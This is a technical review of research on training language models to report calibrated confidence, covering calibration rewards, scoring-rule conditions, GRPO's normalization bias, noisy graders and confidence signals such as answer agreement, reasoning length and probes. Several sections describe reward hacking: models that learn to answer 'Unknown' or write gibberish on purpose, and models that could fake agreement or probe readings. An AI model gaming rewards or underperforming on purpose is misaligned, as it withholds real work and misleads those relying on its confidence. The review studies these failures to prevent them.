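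Direct training is less flexible, because a model trained with one penalty suits one kind of user, while a stated confidence is useful to people with any tolerance for error. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. The share of questions it declined varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 across the separate models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty. Wu and colleagues' failed experiment with thresholds in the prompt also suggests that it is hard to train one model to adjust to different tolerances for error.

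Separate models can still be useful together. Asking the most cautious model first, and moving to a bolder one only when it declines, gave 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.6 queries per question. A majority vote among 16 answers from the boldest model gave 91.1%.

### A supervised alternative

Because reinforcement learning rewards only what the model tries, it may wait a long time for a model that favours high numbers to say "30%". Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the wait. The model answers a question, and a program checks the answer once. Training then reads the probability q that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100% and minimizes

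loss = Σ q × (y − c)²

where c is the confidence, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over all 101 values. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest its true chance of being right. For a fixed answer, the average push is the same as in reinforcement learning with a squared-error penalty, but every possible number contributes each time, in proportion to its probability.

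Tuning three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions took four minutes on four graphics processors. The last two columns show averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA error, before → after | Average error, before → after | Average AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
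| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |

The method takes little compute, but a proper loss didn't guarantee a calibrated model. Qwen remained very overconfident even on the kind of question it had trained on. The method also doesn't improve the answers, whereas Damani and colleagues' reward trains answers and confidence together.

Training on numerical confidence also improved how well the model expressed confidence in words. When Li and colleagues asked the tuned Llama model to express doubt in ordinary prose, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken." GPT-4o's estimates of the confidence these phrases implied had an AUROC of 0.68, close to the 0.67 for the model's explicit numbers and better than the 0.62 for the untuned model's prose. This somewhat eases the worry that a model might learn to give moderate numbers but keep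 an assured tone, although the prompt here had asked for doubt.

### Rewarding confidence in the reasoning

Research in late 2026 has concentrated on questions unlike the training data, where the calibration reward leaves the most error. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state two confidences, one in its answer and one in its reasoning. It adds two penalties to Damani and colleagues' reward, one for a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right and one for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

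They trained on math problems and also re-ran the earlier methods. The table shows averages over six datasets from other fields.

| Model and reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy-only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, calibration reward | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B, accuracy-only | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
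| Qwen3 8B, calibration reward | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B, RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The calibration error fell by about a fifth in both models. Qwen3 also became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5 did not, so its improvement came from stating lower confidence overall.

Lee and Lee's reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both extra terms have weight 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 40%. This push towards understatement will look like better calibration while models are still overconfident, but it would make an already honest model underconfident.

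The penalty on wrong answers is also puzzling because it applies only to confidence in the reasoning, yet when used alone with Qwen2.5, it lowered the error to 0.15. A model could avoid the penalty by always stating 0% confidence in its reasoning and leaving its confidence in the answer unchanged. The two numbers probably fell together because the same parameters produce both, in which case the reward lowered confidence in the answer without ever scoring it.

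## How can a reward for calibration fail?

In the standard calibration reward, the extra point for a right answer keeps the model from failing on purpose. With the squared-error penalty alone, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and says so would earn an average of

0.3 × (−0.49) + 0.7 × (−0.09) = −0.21

If the model wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence instead, the grader would mark the answer wrong and the model would earn 0. Both confidence reports are honest, but the model gets more reward for not trying to answer.

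### A reward has to favour trying

Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking* and work out which rewards prevent it. Write f(s) for the reward for a right answer with stated confidence s, and g(s) for the reward for a wrong one. They ask for three properties:

- *Interpretability*: f rises with s, and g falls.
- *Proper scoring*: the average reward, p × f(s) + (1 − p) × g(s), is highest when s equals the chance p of being right.
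- *Best effort*: an honest model's average reward, p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), rises with p, so a better answer earns more.

They prove that a smooth reward has these properties, allowing for ties, exactly when f(0) ≥ g(0) and some function h that is never positive satisfies

f′(s) = (s − 1) × h(s) and g′(s) = s × h(s)

If h is always negative, there are no ties. The two slopes make honest reporting optimal, and the condition at zero makes effort worthwhile. An honest model's average reward grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls, if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at 0% confidence, it also does at every higher confidence level.

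The squared-error penalty alone fails this test, because f(0) = −1 and g(0) = 0. The standard calibration reward adds a point for being right, which raises f(0) to 0, just enough to pass. Doubling the penalty lowers f(0) back to −1. The table shows what an honest model earns on average in each case.

| Chance of being right | Penalty only | 1 point if right, minus penalty | 1 point if right, minus double penalty |
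|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the calibration penalty has weight k and the model's chance of being right is p, the average reward is p × [1 − k × (1 − p)], which is above zero only when p is above 1 − 1/k. The cut-off is the same for a model that can abstain without penalty and loses k − 1 points for an error. Doubling the calibration penalty (k = 2) therefore has the same effect on effort as a 1-point penalty for errors, and the model does better to give up whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. Some developers may want this, and Tan and colleagues show how to design a reward that favours giving up on weak answers. But a developer who only meant to put more weight on calibration would cause it by accident.

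A model can also raise its average reward by failing only part of the time. Under the double penalty, a model with a 20% chance of being right averages −0.12. If it wrote gibberish on half of its attempts and stated 10% confidence on all of them, it would average −0.08.

### Models that learn to give up

To see whether this happens in practice, Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a range of rewards. They used two sets of math problems (BigMath and DeepMath), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two sources randomly removed from each question. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

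| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 95.4% | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.03% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 point, minus penalty | 95.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| 1 point, minus double penalty | 95.3% | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |

With the penalty alone, the model stopped answering even easy questions. A point for right answers restored nearly all of its accuracy.

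The double penalty had mixed effects. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell by about 15% of its original value on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the 50% cut-off predicts. On DeepMath, it fell to almost zero. But the model kept answering hard BigMath questions, even though it was right only a third of the time. Giving up earns more below the cut-off, but a model won't necessarily learn to do so in training. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether it does. A stronger model, Qwen3 4B, kept answering DeepMath questions under the same reward.

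At the last step of training with the double penalty, all eight attempts at one question named the production company W. Chump & Sons with 60 or 70% confidence. On another question, six attempts gave replies such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, while the other two answered "Hog" with 60% and 70%. On a third, all eight gave up.

A model that fails this way can still score well on measures of confidence. On the modified HotpotQA, the small model Gemma 4 E2B had a higher AUROC with the double penalty than with the ordinary one (0.90 versus 0.73), because "Unknown" at 0% confidence is easy to tell from a right answer. But its accuracy was lower (30% versus 42%). With the penalty alone, its calibration error was only 0.05, although it answered no questions correctly.

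The logarithmic score carries the same risk. With one point for a right answer and the full logarithmic penalty, a model gains by trying only if its chance of being right is above 65%. Under this reward, Qwen2.5's accuracy on the easy modified HotpotQA questions fell to 20%. Reducing the penalty to about a fifth restored accuracy to 63%. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids the problem because its reward trains only the confidence.

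Agents that act over many steps may have a similar weakness. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that earned extra reward for accurate predictions and collapsed into whatever behaviour was best for predicting. Agents without the extra reward did not collapse.

### When the signaller can choose its quality

Tan and colleagues don't discuss biology, but their result shows a limit of the comparison with animal signals. In the trade-off model of the hungry chick, D(q), the gain or loss from an honest signal, had no effect on honesty because begging can't change how hungry the chick is. The average rewards in the first table correspond to D(q). They differ between columns, but the honest number is the best report in every column.

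A model, however, can lower its chance of being right by writing a worse answer. The amount of reward an honest report loses still doesn't affect whether the report is honest, but it does determine whether the model tries to answer correctly. If a chick could choose its own hunger, it too would choose whichever level left it best off. So a trained model needs a reward that pays less for bluffing than for honesty, and more for a right answer with honest confidence than for a wrong answer with honest confidence.

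### Rewards that lean one way

Some rewards that meet all three conditions penalize overstating confidence more than understating it, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues order them from overconfident to underconfident. The table shows how much average reward a model with a 60% chance of being right loses under three of these rewards when it misstates that chance.

| Reward | Stating 40% | Stating 80% | Stating 100% |
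|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.04 | 0.08 | Unlimited |

The Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of s for a right answer and s + log(1 − s) for a wrong one. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes all misstatements lightly and overstatement the least.

The training results roughly followed this order. On the modified HotpotQA, Gemma 4 E2B was overconfident by 59 points after accuracy-only training, by 39 with Overconfidence-1000 and by 2 with the hybrid. The rewards in between followed the order less closely. The squared-error reward left the model 6 points underconfident, while one reward meant to lean further towards underconfidence left it 9 points overconfident. A developer can use a reward's lean to correct a strong bias, but not to set confidence precisely.

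Harsh penalties for overstatement can also slow learning. On easy DeepMath questions, Qwen2.5 reached 33% accuracy with the hybrid reward, compared with 53% after accuracy-only training, even though a better answer always has a higher expected reward under the hybrid. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model starts out overconfident, so the penalty at first favours attempts with low confidence. These attempts are more often wrong, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

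Training can also get stuck. In some runs on the modified HotpotQA, average confidence settled near 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept rising. In one example, the model wrote that its answer came directly from a source and then stated a confidence of 10. It was probably using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. Most repeat runs did not have this problem.

### How the learning rule can undo an honest reward

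Even with a suitable reward, the method that turns rewards into updates can favour overconfidence. The common method of comparing a group of attempts at one question is called *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. It reinforces each attempt according to

(r − m) / (σ + ε)

where r is the attempt's reward, m the group's average, σ the standard deviation of rewards in the group, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division keeps updates at a similar size on every question. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that it also makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain events.

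Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model's attempts all state something close to 70%. The reward is logarithmic. If the event happens, attempts with higher numbers do slightly better, and the reward rises by about 1/0.7 = 1.43 per unit of confidence. If it doesn't happen, lower numbers do better, and the slope is steeper, at 1/0.3 = 3.33. The two pushes balance on average, because

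0.7 × 1.43 = 0.3 × 3.33 = 1

When an event has a 70% chance of happening, the reward keeps the model's confidence at 70% because the surprising outcome is rarer but has a stronger effect. Rewards within a group are also more spread out after that outcome, so dividing by their standard deviation, σ, removes the difference in strength. Each group then moves the model's confidence by about the same amount, upwards 70% of the time and downwards 30% of the time. Confidence therefore keeps rising until it reaches the top of the scale, or falls to the bottom if the event has a 30% chance.

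The same happens with the squared-error score. By the slope condition of Tan and colleagues, the slopes of every smooth proper scoring rule are in the ratio that makes the two pushes balance at the true probability. The division cancels that ratio whichever rule the developer picks.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on a tiny artificial model. They sorted 10,000 yes-or-no questions into 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes", and the model learned to state that chance as a number from 1 to 99%. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of single genes in human cells. The model had to estimate the probability that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity. They compared GRPO with the division, GRPO without it, and two other methods that don't use it.

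| Method | Artificial data: calibration error | Artificial data: AUROC | Gene experiments: calibration error | Gene experiments: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, standard GRPO stated a 99% chance for every category whose true chance was above 50% and a 1% chance for every category below it. All four methods predicted the likelier outcome about equally well, with 75% accuracy on the artificial data and 67 or 68% on the gene experiments, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the difference in calibration.

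*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. It shows that, in large groups, the division trains the model towards the wrong target, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs. In the 70% example, the target becomes about 84%. Once the model states 84%, the target moves to about 93%. With several outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

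They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search the news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Whether they rewarded the squared-error or the logarithmic score, the division made both scores progressively worse, while accuracy stayed about the same. The division mainly harmed calibration, and in these runs it made the forecasts too extreme. So the problem can also occur in large models and on real-world tasks.

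The argument applies when one outcome decides the reward of every attempt in a group, as in forecasting or when the model gives the same answer each time. If a group mixes right and wrong answers, both are divided by the same σ, so the bias should be weaker. Developers can avoid this bias by leaving out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that changes what GRPO optimizes. Tan and colleagues didn't use the division in their experiments, so it can't explain the overconfidence they found.

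### Does calibration compete with accuracy?

Ma and colleagues prove that accuracy and calibration conflict in overconfident models, assuming that right attempts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Under that assumption, a training step that makes right attempts more common also raises average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it, so the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions.

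The proof compares confidence with a fixed accuracy, but the step that raises confidence also raises accuracy. Suppose a model states 90% confidence when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, average confidence rises only from 80% to 82%, so overconfidence shrinks from 30 points to 22. Since confidence must stay between 0 and 100%, making right attempts more common never raises average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. The proof therefore shows that accuracy training raises confidence, but not that it must worsen calibration.

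Their experiments are stronger but less general evidence of a trade-off. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems and tested it on five sets of varying difficulty.

| Training | Average accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.25 |
| Accuracy only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| Standard calibration reward, stated confidence | 56.5% | 0.14 |
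| Separate rewards, stated confidence | 60.8% | 0.13 |

The standard calibration reward scores about four points below the best accuracy-only result. But the two accuracy-only results are themselves three points apart, so most of the gap may come from requiring the model to state a confidence at all.

The average also combines gains and losses. On the three easier sets, the model with the calibration reward scored 2 to 3 points higher than the accuracy-only model that stated its confidence. On the two hardest, it scored 4 and 7 points lower. The hardest sets, from the AIME competition, have only 30 problems each, so these differences are uncertain, but they are consistent with how the reward works. An honest model with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so raising p from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. An accuracy-only reward would add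 0.10 in either case. The calibration reward thus favours progress on problems the model can already mostly solve.

Results on other tasks are similar. On LiveCodeBench, a set of hard programming problems, Ma and colleagues measured 32% accuracy after accuracy-only training and 27% with the calibration reward. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B initially declined to answer 27% of the hard modified HotpotQA questions. Accuracy-only training reduced that to 6%, while training with the calibration reward reduced it to 25%.

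The last row of the table shows the remedy Ma and colleagues propose. It trains the reasoning and answer only on whether the answer is right, and the confidence only on how close it is to a target. This also removes the direct incentive to fail on purpose, since a wrong answer no longer gets any reward for being easy to calibrate. When they used the same signals but did not separate them, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.26.

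The target mixes the result of the attempt with the share of right answers in its group, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the target and the model's reported confidence. As Tan and colleagues note, this isn't a proper scoring rule. If the two parts have equal weight and 60% of attempts are right, the target is 80% for a right attempt and 30% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its attempt is right then does best by always reporting 80% rather than 60%. The method worked well in these tests, but its reward favours overstatement in cases like this. Separating the rewards while keeping a squared-error penalty would avoid that.

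Other methods reduce the conflict without separating the rewards. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that discrimination worsened as GRPO improved accuracy, but that a joint objective improved calibration while matching or beating GRPO's accuracy on two Qwen math models. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) starts with a large calibration bonus and reduces it later so that training can focus on the task. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead increases its calibration reward during training, because that reward never favours switching to a correct answer and helps little until the model gets enough questions right. The best order seems to depend on what the calibration term rewards.

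### When the grader is wrong

All these rewards depend on someone or something marking the answers. Suppose a grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, at random. An answer with a chance p of being right then has a chance

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a

of being marked right, and under a proper scoring rule the model does best by stating this number instead of p.

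| True chance of being right | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | Rejects 10% of right answers | Makes both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 85.5% | 86% |

If the grader marks wrong answers as correct, the model learns to be overconfident, mostly on weak answers. If it marks correct answers as wrong, the model learns to be underconfident, mostly on strong answers. If it makes both errors equally often, the model's confidence shrinks towards 50%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors may have biased their models' confidence.

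Accuracy-only training is less sensitive to random grading errors. As long as the error rates a and b add up to less than 1, a better answer is still more likely to be marked right, so the errors weaken the incentive without reversing it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) simulates such errors by randomly flipping the true verdicts while training a model on Python problems. A grader that is accurate enough to teach a model to solve problems may therefore be too inaccurate to teach it to state its confidence.

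Real graders often repeat the same mistake. If the answer key names the wrong station for *To Serve and Protect*, a model that learns the key's answer gets the most reward by stating 100% confidence in it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, finds that studies concluding an imperfect grader is good enough mostly looked at random label flips, while those concluding bad labels are destructive mostly looked at wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes. The review recommends measuring wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, on the model's own output, at the start and end of training. Separate measurement matters even more for confidence than for accuracy, since the two errors push confidence in opposite directions.

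GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which can make noisy grading worse. When a group's attempts are equally good, their rewards differ only because of the grader's errors, and dividing by a small σ enlarges those differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved quality when a learned reward model did the scoring.

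*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grader with the model itself. The model answers each question several times, training treats the most common answer as right, and the confidence target is the share of attempts that gave the same answer. The grading errors therefore match the model's own mistakes exactly. As training makes the answers more alike, the confidence targets rise too, and the model could end up giving one wrong answer every time with nearly 100% confidence. To slow this, *TTCL* takes the targets from a running record of earlier answers instead of the current ones.

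One reason to train without an answer key is that calibration learned from one may not carry over to other subjects. After training with the standard calibration reward on math, Qwen3-8B was well calibrated on other math problems but had a calibration error of 0.73 on factual questions from Natural Questions. Further training on those questions without an answer key reduced the error to 0.29. Zhang and colleagues prove that their calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between the agreement among the model's answers and the true chance of being right. That gap is largest when the model gives the same false answer every time, and the method then rewards the model for being certain.

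## Are there confidence signals that a model cannot easily fake?

A calibration reward needs a grader who knows the right answer, and the grader's mistakes train the model to report the wrong confidence. An index signal, whose level depends causally on the quality it indicates, would not need a grader. For a language model, this would be a measurable trait that the model can't raise without becoming more likely to be right. Researchers have studied four candidates: agreement among repeated answers, the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, the length of its reasoning, and its internal activity.

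### Agreement among repeated answers

Agreement, the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that match its most common answer, is well calibrated in base models. It indicates correctness because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model with good information tends to repeat the same answer more often than a model that is guessing.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared twelve signals in eight open models. Each model made eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems, mostly in math and science. Agreement was the strongest single signal, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90 depending on the model.

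On multiple-choice questions, luck limits how well any signal can do. Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of the questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. If it knew a share K of the answers and guessed the rest, then

K + (1 − K) × 0.25 = 0.386

which makes K about 0.18. More than half of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, and nothing in the model's output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Even a perfect signal of what the model knows would reach an AUROC of only 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605.

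The main drawback of measuring agreement is the computation it takes. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models in Althoubi's study wrote about 6,300 tokens per answer, so eight answers take about 50,000. When answers are free text, a person or program also has to judge which ones mean the same thing, and 16 answers form 120 pairs.

### The probability of the answer's words

A model computes token probabilities anyway, so this measure needs only one answer. But *SELFDOUBT* points out that commercial reasoning services don't reveal them.

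In principle, a low probability on a model's answer shows that another answer came close, though written reasoning weakens that link. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.72 and a calibration error of 0.36. If the model was overconfident throughout, the average probability was about 99%, so most answers must have been close to 100%. Ranking answers by probability still helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In their math experiment, the ranking was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.52.

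Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In a formula that combined six signals to predict correctness, a higher answer probability raised the predicted chance that an 8-billion-parameter model's answer was correct when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. With reasoning on, then, more probable answers were more often wrong among answers with similar agreement and length. This result comes from a single fit without a margin of error, and the effect did not reverse in the 32-billion-parameter model.

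Rescaling can correct inflated confidence. If answers with a probability of 99% are right 60% of the time, a program can display 60% instead. The order of the answers stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But a correction made for one model may not suit another. When Althoubi fitted the six-signal formula to Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3 models, its AUROC was 0.84, close to the 0.87 of a formula fitted to Olmo 3. But its calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for the formula fitted to Olmo 3.

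### The length of the reasoning

Anyone who can see a model's reasoning can count its words with almost no extra work. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this measure on six reasoning models built from Qwen2.5. Answers tended to be less reliable when the reasoning was longer. For OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, length had an average AUROC of 0.73 over ten datasets, compared with 0.74 for the probability of the generated text. Adding length to stated confidence, after putting both on the same scale, beat either measure alone in nearly every test of the larger models.

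Devic and colleagues trace the link between reasoning length and correctness to "forking" tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model could plausibly continue in several ways. Longer reasoning contains more of these tokens, and counting the 50 most uncertain tokens predicted correctness about as well as length did. Length also predicted correctness among questions of similar difficulty, so length doesn't only reflect difficulty.

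Training could also create the link artificially. GRPO divides each attempt's contribution to the training update by the attempt's length, so a longer wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token. To test this explanation, Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out that division. Both runs rewarded only right answers. The table shows average AUROCs over the ten datasets.

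| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Stated confidence | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| After GRPO | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| After Dr. GRPO | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Length became slightly more informative with either method, so the division by length can't be the whole explanation. Much of that gain came from TriviaQA. The model's stated confidence became less informative. In the 32-billion-parameter models, which had more extensive reasoning training, both signals became more informative.

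Althoubi disputes the idea that response length becomes useful only after reasoning training. On a set of 500 competition math problems, length had its highest AUROC, 0.93, for Gemma 3 27B, which has had no such training. The format of the question seems to matter more. Across models, length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on math problems with open answers and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, where responses vary less in length. Length also lost more accuracy than the other signals when the type of question changed.

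The role of forking tokens is also uncertain. Althoubi found that counting words such as "maybe" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for one model, but only 0.47 after removing the effect of length. The words may be informative mainly because longer texts contain more of them.

The length of a model's reasoning is also easy to change. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong answer had 1.3 to 4.8 times as much reasoning as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, though the two groups overlapped a lot. It then kept the question and answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning with text that should not affect certainty. Some measures of uncertainty changed, and whether they rose or fell depended on how they combined values over the text.

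A related measure tracks how the model's uncertainty changes during its reasoning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarises these changes with features such as the slope of the uncertainty curve, and reports AUROCs of up to 0.81 on grade-school math and logic problems. Padding the text may be less effective against this kind of measure, but the study didn't train a model to try it.

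### Readings of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. It has a more direct link to correctness because the same activations produce the answer. Running a probe takes almost no computation, but the user needs access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Probes vary widely in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The probe in the *Rewarding Doubt* experiment separated them well, while Damani and colleagues' probe barely did, perhaps because it used only the model's final layer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the strongest signal in the middle layers. Before the model had any extra training, their probe flagged 86% of its wrong answers and about 28% of its right ones.

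Even a good probe needs to be tested on new kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues' probe was far less well calibrated outside HotpotQA, because some of the patterns that correlated with correct answers on HotpotQA didn't do so elsewhere.

### When training rewards the trait itself

These traits are cues in the biological sense, informative partly because training doesn't usually reward them directly.

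Suppose a model's repeated answers to the same question agree 90% of the time when it knows the answer and 30% of the time when it guesses. If training adds a bonus for agreement, the model can get the full bonus by repeating one guess. Agreement then rises to 100% on both kinds of question, accuracy stays the same, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. A penalty for long reasoning could similarly make doubtful answers as short as reliable ones. If training uses a probe, the model may also learn to change the probe's reading without improving its answers.

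Some confidence signals are harder to fake than others. A model can shorten its reasoning by leaving out a few sentences, but it can only raise agreement among its answers by changing which answers it gives. If training also rewards correct answers, agreeing on a wrong one reduces the model's reward.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses this to reward agreement while keeping it tied to correctness. The model answers each training question eight times. Let g be the share of the other seven answers that agree with a given answer. The reward is

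1 + w × g for a right answer

w × (1 − g) for a wrong answer

where the weight w rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose w is 1, five answers are right, and the other three all give the same wrong answer. Each right answer earns 1 + 4/7 = 1.57, and each wrong one earns 1 − 2/7 = 0.71. If the three wrong answers had all been different, each would have earned 1. The reward therefore pulls right answers together and pushes wrong ones apart.

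Without the extra point for being right, a Llama model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. A model that is usually wrong can earn most of the agreement reward by giving a different wrong answer each time.

The table shows results with the full reward, averaged over HotpotQA (the training dataset) and three other question-answering datasets. Confidence here is based on how much 16 sampled answers vary in meaning.

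| Model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 42% | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy-only | 45% | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement reward | 43% | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 33% | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy-only | 34% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Agreement reward | 33% | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 43% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
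| Mistral 7B | Accuracy-only | 44% | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | Agreement reward | 44% | 0.13 | 0.80 |

These results mostly support the method. Agreement became a better guide to correctness in all three models, including on datasets they hadn't trained on, and the models stayed about as accurate as before. The improvement also held for nearly every combination of model and measure when the researchers tried four other ways of computing confidence from the same samples.

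However, the AUROC figures probably overstate how well the method works. A question counts as right only if at least half of the 16 answers are right, so one with widely scattered answers can never count as right. This rule therefore inflates the AUROC of training that scatters a model's answers.

The reward also doesn't favour calibrated agreement. Suppose w is 1, the model's favourite answer has a chance p of being right, and its alternatives are all different and all wrong. The favourite earns more than an alternative exactly when p is above 50%. If p is 60%, training pushes agreement towards 100%, not 60%. Longer training could therefore make the model overconfident again, though calibration error was still falling slowly when these runs ended.

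On hard questions, the final weight of 1.2 discourages the rare right answers from which a model could learn. An answer that no other attempt gave earns 1.2 if it is wrong but only 1 if it is right. This may be one reason Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose only to 27%, compared with 31% after accuracy-only training.

### Training words to follow agreement

Someone who asks a model a question once can't see how much its answers would agree if they asked eight times. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by researchers at Yale and Google, trains a model to report that agreement. The model states a confidence for each sentence it writes, and the reward is higher when that confidence is close to the agreement among its sampled answers. Smaller parts of the reward depend on accuracy, calibration and format.

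The model also predicts what share of its own confidence numbers will be close to the measured agreement. The researchers compute

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

and, for responses whose numbers match agreement better than the group's average, multiply that part of the training push by 1 + Z. A model that predicts 90% when the actual share is 40% has a Z of 0.75, so the push is multiplied by 1.75. A perfect prediction would double it.

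The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and tested on ten datasets. The table shows how well stated confidence matched agreement, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Before | After ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve their scores. A second language model then turned the trained models' numbers into hedging phrases with almost no loss, giving scores of 0.82 and 0.83.

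Ordinary reinforcement learning taught Qwen3 to match its agreement on PopQA, where its score rose from 0.53 to 0.75, but its scores fell on most of the other datasets. Self-prediction prevented these declines. The effect is surprisingly large for a factor that at most doubles one part of the update, and the researchers report the best settings for each experiment, so the result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

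A model can close the gap between its stated confidence and how often its answers agree by changing either one. For example, it could give the same answer every time and always state 100% confidence. The rewards for accuracy and calibration discourage this when the repeated answer is wrong, so the method still needs an answer key for part of its reward.

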